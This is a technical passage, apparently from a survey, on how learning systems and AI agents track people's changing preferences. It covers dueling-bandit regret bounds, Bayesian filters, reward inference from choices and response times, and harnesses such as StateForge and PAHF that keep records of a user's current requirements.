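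### Regret when the learner also chooses what to compare

NS-DPO learns from comparisons that already exist. An assistant that learns while serving someone also chooses which options to show, and it learns nothing about the others. Researchers study this as a *dueling bandit*. In each of T rounds, the learner picks two of K options and sees which one the person prefers. If a\*ₜ is the best option in round t, and aₜ and bₜ are the ones shown, *dynamic regret* is

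Σ ½ [P(a\*ₜ beats aₜ) + P(a\*ₜ beats bₜ) − 1].

Because the best option can change from round to round, dynamic regret compares the learner with an agent that always knows the current preference. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) shows why this matters with a two-option example. The person always prefers the first option in half of the rounds and the second in the rest. A learner that shows only the first option has no regret compared with the best fixed choice, because both options are equally good overall, but its dynamic regret over 1,000 rounds is 250.

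No learner can keep dynamic regret low if preferences may reverse every round, so the guarantees depend on how much preferences change. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) proves that, ignoring logarithms, regret grows as √(SKT) when the T rounds fall into S stable periods, so four times as many periods double the regret. With fixed preferences, a good learner's regret after m rounds is about √(Km). If it starts afresh in each of S periods of length T/S, the total is S × √(KT/S) = √(SKT).

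For gradual drift, let V be the sum over rounds of the largest change in any pairwise probability. A learner that restarts every Δ rounds incurs regret of about T√(K/Δ) from repeated learning and VΔ from relying on old data. These terms are equal when Δ is about (T√K/V)^(2/3). The regret is then about V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3), so eight times as much drift doubles it. Saha and Gupta prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case, for either kind of change.

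Their own algorithm keeps a weight for each option instead of restarting. After every round, it gives each option a small share of the total weight, so that one with a long record of losses can recover quickly. The √(SKT) bound requires setting the algorithm's parameters using S. If S is unknown, the bound worsens to S√(KT), so nine stable periods multiply it by nine rather than three.

Detecting changes can remove the need to know S in advance. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives a method that needs neither the number of changes nor the number of rounds, although its guarantee counts only the better of the two options shown. A second method adds change detection to any algorithm designed for fixed preferences. This adds regret of about K√(MT), where M is the number of stable periods.

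Kleine Buening and Saha go further and count only changes in which option is best. If a traveller always prefers flight 1 but keeps changing their mind about flights 2 and 3, none of those changes count. Their algorithm drops an option once another has beaten it by more than chance would explain, and restarts when no options are left. Because a dropped option may improve undetected, the algorithm brings all the options back for trial periods of random length. Its regret grows as K√(ST), where S now counts changes of the best option, and the algorithm doesn't need S as an input.

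Ignoring changes that are brief or make little difference would be better still. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) count a shift only when every option has incurred substantial regret over some stretch of rounds. They show that in general no learner can achieve low regret by this measure. In their counterexample, option 1 narrowly beats 2, 2 narrowly beats 3, and 1 always beats 3, but a coin toss in each round decides whether to reverse all three preferences. Always showing option 2 would incur almost no regret, but every pair is tied on average, so the learner can't discover which option is safe. Its regret over T rounds can reach at least T/8 without a significant shift.

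The Bradley-Terry model rules out this example, because if people narrowly prefer A to B and B to C, the model implies that they prefer A to C only fairly narrowly. Under conditions that the Bradley-Terry model satisfies, Suk and Agarwal give an algorithm whose regret grows as √(KLT), where L is the unknown number of significant shifts. Assuming that each option has a single hidden score can therefore misrepresent people's preferences, but it also makes changes in them easier to track.

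### Forgetting only what has changed

All these remedies treat old data alike, but a traveller who switches to late flights may still want an aisle seat. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, argue that most drift is partial in this way and that forgetting should be too. Their learner represents each pairing of a user and a response with 128 features, and tracks how uncertain it is in each direction of that space. It tries responses it is less sure about when its recent predictions for the user have been poor. In standard methods, new data only reduce uncertainty. PEARL adds some back when a prediction error exceeds the user's running average, by adding

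η (r − r̂)² g gᵀ

to the matrix that records uncertainty. Here r is the rating, r̂ the prediction, g the feature vector and η a small constant, so only directions related to the mistake become uncertain again. If a change affects s of d feature directions, discounting everything adds about d/s times as much uncertainty as necessary. With five of 128 directions affected, this is about 25 times.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. After pretraining, they inverted all the ratings from half these people.

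| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| PEARL without the added uncertainty | 0.616 |
| Always choosing the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
| Best of three sliding windows | 0.560 |
| Choosing at random | 0.542 |
| Pretrained model with no updates | 0.541 |

All three sliding windows and a discount of 0.99 did worse than a learner that never restored uncertainty. A discount of 0.999 made no difference, and restarting came within two points of PEARL. Forgetting everything at the same rate can therefore be worse than not forgetting. But the methods that kept learning retrained their reward predictions on at most the latest 2,000 observations, so even those without explicit forgetting stopped training on older data. Without drift, PEARL scored 0.681 and choosing the highest predicted rating scored 0.684.

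The test differs from the argument for PEARL in an important way, because no user changed one taste while keeping another. Inverting all of a user's ratings changes everything about that user, so the drift was partial only across the population. The results also come from ten passes through the same interactions. After one pass, which is closer to real use, PEARL was 1.3 points behind the simple method when a quarter of the users had changed, had no significant lead when half had, and led by 4.7 points when three quarters had. The online feedback also consisted of numerical ratings, which give a learner more information than comparisons do.

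PEARL's error threshold seems to matter less than the direction of forgetting. Adding uncertainty after every interaction, whatever the error, still scored 0.637, so the method doesn't depend on detecting changes accurately.

### Choosing a discount when the pace of change is unknown

The formula behind the NS-DPO bound, γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), shows how the discount should respond to drift, although B, the length of the path the true parameters follow, is known only in simulations. Four times as much drift doubles the distance between γ and 1. In the first NS-DPO experiment, B was about 3.14, which gives a discount of about 0.94, well within the range that worked.

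A practical alternative is to try several discounts and keep the one that best predicts the newest comparisons. In the flight example, suppose the learner sets aside the last five choices, all of them B, and fits the other 75. It then gives B a probability of 20% without a discount, 55% with 0.95 and 79% with 0.90, so it would choose 0.90. But five choices are very few, and setting aside more would mean including older ones. With fewer than five, one mistaken choice could decide the result. The test also measures how fast preferences have been changing, which may be a poor guide to how fast they will change next. A learner could instead model how the preference changes and use filtering to estimate its current value, but the model requires assumptions about that change.

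Adaptive methods avoid choosing a rate but lose some performance as a result. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) studies ordinary bandits, where the learner sees a numerical reward for one option at a time. Even if the rewards contain no noise, an option may improve while the learner isn't trying it, so the learner has to keep checking, and how often depends on how much change to expect. Zhang proves that a single policy without this information must do worse than policies that have it, by an amount that grows at least as fast as (T/A)^(1/4), where A is the number of options. For an assistant, checking means occasionally suggesting something the person has repeatedly turned down.

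The right remedy also depends on whether the person has changed at all. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate Bradley-Terry model for each participant in their kidney study and tested it on that person's later sessions. For people whose answers and apparent reasoning were both unstable, errors increased with the number of questions since training, and the increase was significant for three of the four sessions used for training. Discounting older choices is meant to correct this pattern. But some of these participants may have been answering partly at random, in which case discounting only discards data that would have helped average out the noise. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent choices more weight when a change is genuine and using noise-resistant fitting when it isn't, though they did not test either on their data. They conclude that a learner often can't tell from choices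 alone which case applies, so it may need to ask people for their reasons.

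## Inferring what a person wants now from recent behaviour

An agent can treat a person's current preference as a hidden state and keep a probability for each value it might have. Each new choice updates these probabilities, so the agent can track changes in what the person wants without retraining its model. Discounts, windows and restarts instead control how much old evidence a learner keeps.

### A filter with two states

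Suppose a person prefers either Coke or Sprite at any given time and picks the preferred drink 90% of the time. An agent is 99.9% sure the person prefers Coke, then sees the person choose Sprite several times in a row.

Let b be the agent's belief in Coke, and let s be the chance that the preference switches, in either direction, before each choice. The agent first allows for a switch:

b′ = (1 − s)b + s(1 − b).

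It then applies Bayes' rule to the choice. The person picks Sprite with probability 0.1 if they prefer Coke and 0.9 if they don't, so after a choice of Sprite the new belief is

0.1b′ / (0.1b′ + 0.9(1 − b′)).

If the agent assumes that preferences never change, s is zero and each choice of Sprite divides the odds on Coke by nine. The odds start at 999 to 1 and fall to 111, 12.3, 1.37 and then 0.15, so the agent's belief in Coke first drops below one half after the fourth choice. If s is 5%, the belief falls from 99.9% to 94.9% before the first choice, and to 67.4% after the person chooses Sprite. It falls to 65.7% before the second choice, and to 17.5% after the person chooses Sprite again.

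| Choices of Sprite so far | Belief in Coke, no change possible | Belief in Coke, 5% chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 99.1% | 67.4% |
| 2 | 92.5% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 13.2% | 0.9% |

The 5% makes so much difference because it removes most of the agent's initial certainty, turning odds of 999 to 1 into about 19 to 1. It also makes the agent's belief level off at about 99.3%, no matter how many times in a row the person chooses Coke.

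Reacting faster also makes the agent more likely to mistake slips for a change in preference. Someone who still prefers Coke will pick Sprite twice running in about one of every 100 pairs of choices, which is enough to mislead this agent, although a single choice of Coke then brings its belief that they prefer Coke back to 70%. The agent's response also depends heavily on the assumed rate at which preferences change. At 1% it needs three choices of Sprite to switch its estimate to Sprite, and at 10% it needs only one, because a real change is then about as likely as a slip.

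The same method works with more than two states. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), which estimates whether a driver is about to change lanes, describes the general form as a hidden Markov model. The designer supplies a starting distribution, a matrix of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and a model of how likely each observation is in each state. The matrix in that work stays the same over time. Applied to preferences, this would mean treating a person's preferences as equally likely to change in an ordinary week and in the week they start a new job.

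With two states, the update is simpler in log-odds. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) uses a filter to predict whether a language model's reasoning will succeed, and adds the evidence from each observation to the log-odds predicted beforehand. In the drinks example, each choice adds or subtracts ln 9, or about 2.2. A remark or a rating could contribute in the same way if the agent knew how likely it was in each state.

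A language model doesn't necessarily make such updates when the choices are in its prompt. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?* tested Google's 2024 Gemma 2 models on recommending flights to a user whose preferences they had to infer. The models did much worse than an optimal Bayesian model, and their recommendations did not improve as they saw more of the user's choices. Newer models may do better, but an explicit filter at least makes the assumptions about how preferences change visible.

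### Inferring changing weights on several objectives

Many preferences are matters of degree, such as how much someone cares about speed compared with cost. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) therefore represent preferences as weights. Their method, Dynamic Preference Inference (DPI), controls a simulated agent that receives five separate rewards at each step. In one task, the agent queues for food, and the rewards concern progress, time, fairness, energy and meeting a deadline. A vector ω of five positive weights that add up to 1 represents how much each reward matters now, and DPI keeps a distribution over ω.

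At every step, DPI does the following:

1. A recurrent neural network reads the last three states and outputs a mean and a spread for each of five hidden numbers. A softmax function turns any draw of these numbers into weights.
2. The agent draws eight sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest predicted value, ω · V(s, ω), where V lists the predicted return on each objective.
3. The policy chooses an action based on the current state and these weights.

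Once training is over, the weights can move from step to step while the networks stay fixed. During training, the inference network maximises

β E[ω · G] − KL(q ‖ N(0, I)),

where G lists the estimated returns, q is the distribution over the hidden numbers and β sets how strongly the evidence counts. The first term favours weights under which recent behaviour earns a high return. The second penalises distance from a standard normal distribution, which keeps the weights close to equal unless there is evidence against it. Two further terms align the weights with the direction of the returns and make the network's prediction agree with the weights that the agent selects. The policy and the value estimates learn at the same time by ordinary reinforcement learning.

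In the queue, the agent can wait or cut in. Sudden crowds, slow service or a loss of energy make food more urgent. In a second task, the agent crosses a maze in which deadlines shorten, hazards appear and movement can start to use twice as much energy. Cao and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested every version on 200 episodes.

| Method | Success in the queue | Success in the maze |
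|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of weights | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| Weights that follow rules for each event | 25.1% | 0.0% |
| DPI | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Reward for success only | 46.9% | 61.1% |
| Oracle, which sees the events and adjusts the weights continuously | 49.3% | 62.9% |

DPI did far better than the fixed weights, and in a third task with a simulated running robot it succeeded 81% of the time, against 53% for rule-based weights. Removing its memory of earlier states hurt performance considerably. But in both the queue and the maze, an agent with a single fixed reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise succeeded more often than DPI, although its average return over all the objectives was lower. The goal stayed the same in these tasks and only the best way to reach it changed, so the shifting weights are closer to a situational preference than to drift.

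DPI also infers weights from returns, with no human choices involved. Suppose one objective currently returns 8 and another 2. Equal weights give a score of 5, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 7.4, so training favours the objective with the higher return. Cao and colleagues intend this, since it stops the agent from pursuing what it can't currently achieve. In an assistant it could be a serious mistake, because a traveller doesn't stop wanting a nonstop flight when few are available. To apply DPI to a person, a designer would have to replace the returns with a model of how the person's weights produce their choices.

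An agent could also learn a set of policies for different trade-offs in advance and switch between them. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose an agent that starts with a default policy, reads the user's facial expressions or tone of voice after each action, and moves to a nearby policy if the reaction suggests a mismatch. They did not test the idea, and they point out that the agent corrects itself only after it has done something the user dislikes.

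### Inferring a reward from choices and response times

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses a model that predicts a person's next choice between two responses from past comparisons in its prompt. Each comparison has a vector φ, which lists how the features of the two responses differ, and a label z, which is 1 if the person chose the second response and −1 if they chose the first. The person's reward is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights θ, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

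The paper's theory concerns a simplified transformer with one layer. It estimates θ by averaging zφ over the examples and multiplying the average by a matrix U, which is learned in training and is the same for everyone. The estimate can't be right for everyone, because choices level off as preferences get stronger. With a single feature that always differs by 1, the average choice is tanh(θ/2). The table shows what happens if U is correct for someone whose θ is 1.

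| True θ | Average choice | Estimate from choices, with fixed U | Average response time | Estimate from choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.65 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 2.09 | 0.12 | 4 |

The model understates the strongest preference by almost half, and more examples don't help, because they only make the average choice more precise. The paper concludes that choices alone cannot identify a new person's reward. That conclusion is broader than the theorem, which covers only a fixed linear conversion of averaged choices. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the comparisons are varied enough, an ordinary fit recovers θ from enough choices, because it applies the right curve instead of a fixed multiplier. The problem is more serious with few choices. Someone who picks Coke over Sprite five times out of five may like it somewhat more or vastly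 more, and the choices barely distinguish the two.

Response times help because people tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. The paper uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence at a rate equal to the difference in reward, and answers when the total reaches ½ or −½. In this model,

θ · φ = ½ × (average choice) / (average response time).

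The right-hand side is proportional to θ, so one matrix can now work for everybody. The model trains by predicting z/t, where t is the response time, for a comparison it hasn't seen.

In a simulation, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on people from two groups and tested it on a third. Its accuracy fell from 92.5% on the familiar groups to 69.4% on the new one without response times, but only from 90.5% to 87.5% with them. A second test used real data from 42 people choosing between pairs of gambles over food. With 16 examples in the prompt, response times raised accuracy on new people from 63.1% to 70.5%. With four examples, they raised it only from 58.1% to 60.5%.

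"New" here means a different person, and neither test followed someone whose preferences changed. If the prompt contains eight choices from before a change and eight from after, the simplified model weights them equally when averaging, as a static fit would. The theory also relies on averaging answers from many people who share the same reward, but an assistant has one user, who may answer slowly because of an interruption such as a phone call. The paper acknowledges that reliable response times may be hard to collect.

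### Keeping several possible goals in plain language

DPI needs a list of objectives, and in-context adaptation needs features that describe every option. People in conversation can want things that aren't on any such list. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12 people, and later adds that it must contain no dairy.

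Their method, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), keeps a collection of possible goal lists in ordinary language. It uses existing language models and requires no training. Its input is the transcript, and after a round of dialogue it updates the collection in three steps:

1. A model proposes new lists, which can include goals that the person has implied but not stated.
2. A model removes lists that have become irrelevant or unlikely.
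3. A model ranks the remaining lists, and the agent then acts on the likeliest or asks another question.

In the probabilistic version, the ranking works like a tournament. The model looks at 30% of the possible pairs and decides which list in each pair better represents what the person wants. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If the lists seem equally likely, both get one win point, and if they seem equally unlikely, both get one loss point. A list with W win points and L loss points has an estimated win rate of

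(W + 1) / (W + L + 2),

which is the mean of a Beta distribution. The agent treats a list as reliable if this mean is at least 85% and the variance of the distribution is at most 0.02. Three straight wins are enough, since they give a mean of 7/8. A list that has lost once needs eight wins.

These win rates are not probabilities that a goal is correct. Two nearly identical lists can both score over 85%. Querying the language model for more comparisons on the same transcript also shrinks the variance, so the agent can become more confident without any new information from the person.

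Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates included rewordings of the right answer, pairwise ranking found it every time, while asking a model directly succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When a model generated the candidates itself, pairwise ranking was right only 33% of the time, about the same as the simpler methods. Ranking therefore seems easier than generating candidates, and the agent depends on the right goal being among them.

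In the full tests, language models played users who were shopping, directing a household robot or requesting code. Human raters gave the shopping baskets from the two versions of GOOD 75% and 77%, compared with 65% for an agent that read the whole conversation. For the robot's actions, the scores were 63% and 62%, compared with 44%. Most of the other results rely on language models as judges. Ma and colleagues justify this by reporting correlations of 0.99 and 0.85 between human and model scores, but both figures can be reproduced from the averages of only three methods, so they are weak evidence that the models judge as humans do.

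Each simulated user also had a fixed profile and revealed it gradually, so the tests don't show whether GOOD promptly drops a goal that the person no longer has. If the person says outright that a goal no longer applies, the agent can interpret that much more easily than a change in behaviour.

### What a change in behaviour can mean

A filter estimates a hidden state but doesn't show what that state represents. Someone who switches from Coke to Sprite may have permanently changed their taste, or may want Sprite only in certain circumstances. They may have picked it by accident, or they may still be finding out which drink they like.

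Real behaviour is often ambiguous about what a person wants now. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in data on how people engage with online content. In 77% of them, the person kept returning to the same category, and in 13% the interest faded. Sudden bursts are among the difficult cases because they can reflect a temporary need, curiosity about an event or the start of a lasting interest.

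Suppose an agent's log shows that a person ordered five Cokes and then five Sprites. One explanation is that their taste changed after the fifth drink. Another is that they always want Coke in the afternoon and Sprite in the evening, because caffeine keeps them awake, and that after the fifth drink they switched from ordering in the afternoon to ordering in the evening. If the log doesn't record the time, and each explanation gives every choice a probability of 0.9, then both give the ten choices the same probability, 0.9¹⁰ or about 35%. More evening orders won't help distinguish the explanations, since both predict Sprite.

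The filter's arithmetic is the same whether its hidden state represents a taste or a time of day, but the consequences for the person differ. If they then always alternate between an afternoon Coke and an evening Sprite, the filter that assumes a 5% chance of switching eventually predicts the wrong drink every time, because it predicts a repeat of the latest choice. A much simpler model that used the time of day would predict every choice correctly.

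The agent has to see another afternoon choice to tell the explanations apart. A lasting change predicts Sprite with 90% probability, while a situational preference predicts Coke with 90% probability, so one afternoon Coke multiplies the odds of the situational explanation by nine. Adding times to the old log would not be enough, because the person chose every Coke in the afternoon and every Sprite in the evening. If the person no longer orders in the afternoon, the agent can ask what they would want then.

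Choices can also depend on how far off the options are, which is less obvious than the time of day. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which reviews research on how preferences change, notes that people often plan to wait for a better reward when both options are far off, but prefer the immediate one as the moment approaches. A traveller might choose the cheap early flight when booking a month ahead, but the later one when booking the night before. In a log without the booking date, this would look like a change of taste.

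People may be able to say which changes in their preferences will last. In the final survey of their study of everyday preferences, Li and colleagues asked participants whether changes had been temporary or lasting. Researchers can compare these answers with the recorded ratings.

### Recognising noise

Asking the same question again soon afterwards will reveal whether a person's answers are inconsistent. Suppose each answer has an independent 10% chance of being a slip. If the person's preference stays the same, two answers to the same question disagree 18% of the time, whether they are minutes or weeks apart. If the preference reverses between two sessions, answers within each session still disagree 18% of the time, but answers from different sessions disagree 82% of the time. A learner can therefore separate noise from change by comparing the two rates, without knowing in advance how much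 of either to expect.

Keswani and colleagues' kidney study permits this comparison because each repeated question appeared twice per session. They also found that people gave less stable answers if they took longer to respond or faced choices that were close according to their own fitted model. This fits the idea that slow responses indicate weak preferences. An agent might reasonably give less weight to a reversal between two options the person hardly distinguishes.

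Another possibility is to measure the preference in two ways. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) analyses experiments in which the same people chose between options and stated how much they valued them. If we assume, for example, that preferences and noise are independent and normally distributed, combining the two measures can separate real differences in preference from noisy decisions. In the drinks example, someone who picks Sprite but still rates Coke much higher probably chose Sprite by mistake. The experiments compare different people, so an assistant tracking one person's preferences would need to collect ratings repeatedly.

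### A person who is still learning what they like

The remaining case is harder because the person's choices change systematically although the underlying preference doesn't. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many film genres before discovering that they most enjoy thrillers. The reward they get from each genre stays the same, but at first they don't know what it is. A recommender observes which films they choose but not how much they enjoy them.

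What the recommender can learn depends on how the person learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the person has *no regret* in the long run, meaning that their average loss of enjoyment, compared with always choosing the best genre, shrinks to zero. The recommender can then do well by treating the person's last choice as the best option. With rewards between 0 and 1, its total loss is at most 1 more than the person's.

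But the recommender can't learn how the person ranks the other genres. Someone who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else or enjoy every genre equally, and has no regret in either case. Whatever method the recommender uses, its estimate must be badly wrong for at least one of these two kinds of viewer, and observing them for longer doesn't help. This would matter if thrillers became unavailable and the recommender had to suggest something else.

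More is possible if the person keeps choosing all the genres, with better ones more often. The second model assumes that they choose option a with probability proportional to exp(βR̂(a)), where R̂ is their current estimate of the reward, and that this estimate approaches the truth. The recommender can then work backwards from the share p(a) of past choices that went to each option:

R(a) = (1/β) × [log p(a) − average of log p over all options],

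plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. If someone has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries and β is 1, the estimated rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96.

The person's early experiments distort these shares, but their influence fades as the person learns. If the person's total error grows as the square root of the number of choices, the recommender's does too, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of choices halves its average error. The guarantee is weak for options that people rarely choose, and the recommender has to know β. Nobody has yet tested these mathematical results on real viewers. They also assume that the true reward is fixed, so weighting all past choices equally becomes a disadvantage again if the viewer later tires of thrillers.

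An agent can do lasting harm if it mistakes a person's learning for noise in their choices. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that hears which option a person requests and then decides which one they get. Only the person finds out how good it was. If the person knows what they want and sometimes requests the wrong option by mistake, the robot should provide whatever they have requested most often. But a person who is still learning might know Coke well and happen to get a flat Sprite the first time they try it. They go back to requesting Coke, the robot keeps serving it, and neither ever discovers that the person would have preferred Sprite. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen when the robot provides the most-requested option and the person always requests what has seemed best so far.

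The proposed remedy is for the robot to keep providing every option occasionally, but less and less often. If the person most often requests whatever has been best on average, the person and the robot eventually settle on the right option. Some people who choose badly on their own are also easy to help. Someone who repeats a request after every good experience and switches after every bad one never settles down, but the robot can infer from each request how the last option turned out. In the simplest case, where every experience is either good or bad, this lets the robot do as well as if it had seen the outcomes itself.

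Reactions after the experience can also help distinguish learning about one's tastes from a lasting change in them. If someone rated Coke poorly whenever they drank it and moved to Sprite after trying it, they were probably learning. If they used to enjoy Coke and now rate the same drink poorly, their taste has probably changed. Both explanations lead the agent to serve Sprite today, but a learner's early choices were never good evidence of what they liked, while the early choices of someone whose taste changed were accurate at the time.

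Discovering a preference and forming one can also overlap. According to *Constructive Alignment*, choosing something can itself change how much a person likes it, mostly when their initial preference is weak or uncertain. Someone who tries Sprite for the first time may therefore be doing both at once, in which case even perfect records of their choices and reactions may not show which came first.

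## Keeping a record of current requirements and correcting it

Once an agent has worked out what a person wants, it can write this in a record outside the model's weights, read the record before acting, and edit it when the person's preferences change. An edit takes effect at once, without retraining, and the person can check what the record contains. Developers who build on another company's model often have no alternative, because they can't change its weights. The agent can still make mistakes if the record is inaccurate or the model doesn't follow it.

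### A record that follows the conversation

StateForge, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues released in September 2026, keeps a record of the active requirements during a single conversation. It is a *harness*, meaning software around a language model that manages what the model reads and does, and it works without any training. After each message from the user, it does the following:

1. A language model called the tracker works out which requirements the message adds, withdraws or replaces, and updates the record.
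2. The tracker removes any conclusions that depended on a requirement that no longer applies.
3. StateForge inserts the record into the prompt between the earlier conversation and the user's latest message. The requirements are then close to the point where the model starts its answer, and the earlier part of the prompt stays the same, so the system can reuse its processing of it.
4. The main model answers. A final check compares the answer with a separate record of formatting conventions and can make the model try again.

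Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested this on 125 tasks, such as writing code and querying databases, in which a simulated user revises the request over many messages. A 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model attempted every task, and each answer received a score from 0 to 1.

| What the model receives | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The final request in a single message | 0.778 |
| The whole conversation | 0.367 |
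| The conversation with a rolling summary (Deep Agents) | 0.354 |
| The conversation in compacted form (OpenHarness) | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's record | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the true final requirements | 0.549 |

Shortening the conversation made little difference. Zhang, Cao and colleagues point out that a summary can keep both an old requirement and its replacement, so the model has to work out which one applies. StateForge raised the score by 0.100 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.171), about a quarter of the drop in the model's score when it worked from the conversation instead of a single request.

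A perfect tracker would recover about 44% of the loss. The rest remains even when the prompt contains exactly the right requirements. The single-message condition also gives the model the right requirements, but without the conversation, so the old messages probably mislead it. Deleting them might help if the record were perfect, but if the tracker had made mistakes, the model would have no way to detect them.

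Restating the current requirements in any form may help as much as keeping a structured record of them. In a second run, Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared StateForge with two kinds of recap that used as many model calls and tokens. StateForge scored 0.428 and the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441, and neither difference from StateForge was statistically significant. Both differences were smaller than the change in StateForge's own score between the two runs. However, with 125 tasks, the comparison could easily miss a real advantage of several points, so it doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

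The quality of the tracker matters. The system scored 0.156 with a 2-billion-parameter tracker, 0.312 with a 4-billion one, and 0.399 with a 9-billion one, which was not significantly below its score with the 122-billion one. Using the smallest tracker was probably worse than keeping no record, since the system scored 0.367 from the conversation alone in the first run. But in a separate evaluation, one round of training in which a larger model corrected its attempts raised the 2-billion-parameter tracker's score from 0.266 to 0.445.

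The main model can also learn to track the requirements itself. Zhang, Cao and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on examples of a teacher model updating the requirements in its reasoning. This raised its score on revised requests from 0.296 to 0.461 without a harness, but lowered its score on single requests from 0.745 to 0.718.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues found in the failures they read that models often correctly dropped withdrawn requirements. In tasks that required calling software functions, a common mistake was putting a new value in the wrong place, as when an agent applies "make it Tuesday" to the wrong leg of a trip.

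### Rewriting the request or starting again

An agent in the middle of a task also has to decide what to do with its earlier work. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used part of DynaRev, their test of web agents, to compare several ways of responding to a revision. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, could rewrite all the instructions so far as one request, clear its action history, or clear the history and reset the browser.

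| Response to each revision | Share of requirements met | Steps | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.647 | 50.3 | 807 |
| Rewrite the request | 0.718 | 44.9 | 659 |
| Clear the history | 0.648 | 53.6 | 667 |
| Clear the history and rewrite | 0.663 | 52.8 | 673 |
| Reset the browser | 0.586 | 59.7 | 692 |
| Reset the browser and rewrite | 0.525 | 61.5 | 844 |

For the Boston traveller, a rewritten request might be "Find the cheapest nonstop flight from Los Angeles to Boston, but only choose an overnight flight if daytime flights cost over 150 dollars more". Like a record, the rewritten request has to keep the condition, not just the result the condition gave at the time.

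Rewriting raised the score by 0.071 when the agent kept everything else, but by only 0.015 when the agent also cleared its history. Rewriting lowered the score by 0.061 after a browser reset. A clear statement of the goal therefore seems to help most when the agent can still use what it has already found. Keeping the history helped here, even though old messages seemed to mislead the model in the StateForge test. One likely reason is that a web agent's history contains fares and search results as well as outdated instructions. The comparison used only one model and gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

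### Questions before acting and corrections afterwards

StateForge and rewriting both rely on the user to announce each change. If the user doesn't, the agent may find out only when it gets something wrong. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a method for this situation, called Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF). The agent starts with no information about a user and builds a file of short notes in ordinary language.

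When the user asks for something, the agent retrieves the notes most similar to the request. If the notes don't make clear what the user wants, the agent asks a question and stores the answer. It then acts, and the user can correct it if the result is wrong. In an example from Liang and colleagues, Kate asks for a drink, and the agent asks a question and learns that she likes Coke. The next day she is sleepy and the agent brings Coke again, so she tells it that she prefers tea when sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but she now prefers coffee and corrects it again.

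The agent turns each answer or correction into a note as follows:

1. A language model decides whether the feedback contains any personal information. "Thank you" doesn't, so the agent ignores it.
2. A language model condenses the feedback into a short note.
3. The agent finds the existing note most similar to the new one. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, a language model combines the two, and the result replaces the old note. Otherwise the agent adds the new note to the file.

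The similarity threshold has to distinguish notes about the same preference from notes about different ones. If "Kate likes Sprite most now" is not similar enough to "Kate's favourite drink is Coke", the agent keeps both and may retrieve either. If the agent merges notes too readily, it may combine separate preferences.

In the merging prompt, Liang and colleagues ask the model for a summary that "incorporates both pieces of information without redundancy", but they don't tell it to prioritize newer information. The model has to infer from words such as "now" that it should drop the old preference. They use a second prompt to detect whether feedback signals a change, but don't explain how the agent uses the result.

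An exception can also disappear when the main preference changes. In one example, the agent knows that Avery's favourite drink is herbal tea, but that Avery prefers iced tea when thirsty. After Avery switches from herbal tea to coffee, the agent retrieves only the preference for coffee. Either the merging deleted the exception or the retrieval step left it out. Avery had described a complete change of preferences, so dropping the exception may have been right, but the agent never checked whether it was.

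### How many mistakes the two kinds of feedback prevent

Liang and colleagues also analyse the method mathematically. The agent does T tasks, during which the user's preferences change K times, and its loss is the number of tasks it gets wrong. In a fraction γ of the tasks, the request is ambiguous, meaning that even the best guess from what the agent knows has at least some fixed chance of being wrong.

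The first result is that an agent that never uses corrections and considers every request clear can make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of requests, T. Suppose the user switches from Coke to Sprite at a random point among 1,000 requests. The agent sees the same requests no matter when the switch happens, so its choices can't depend on the timing. At request t, the chance that the switch has already happened is t/1,000, so the agent's best plan is to bring Coke for the first half and Sprite for the second. It still makes about 250 mistakes on average, or T/4.

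The second result concerns questions. Suppose each question has m possible answers, and every answer divides the remaining probability of a wrong action by at least m. After k questions, the chance of a mistake is at most m^(−k). If the agent also corrects its record after the first mistake following each change, the expected number of mistakes over all T tasks is

O(K + γT m^(−k)).

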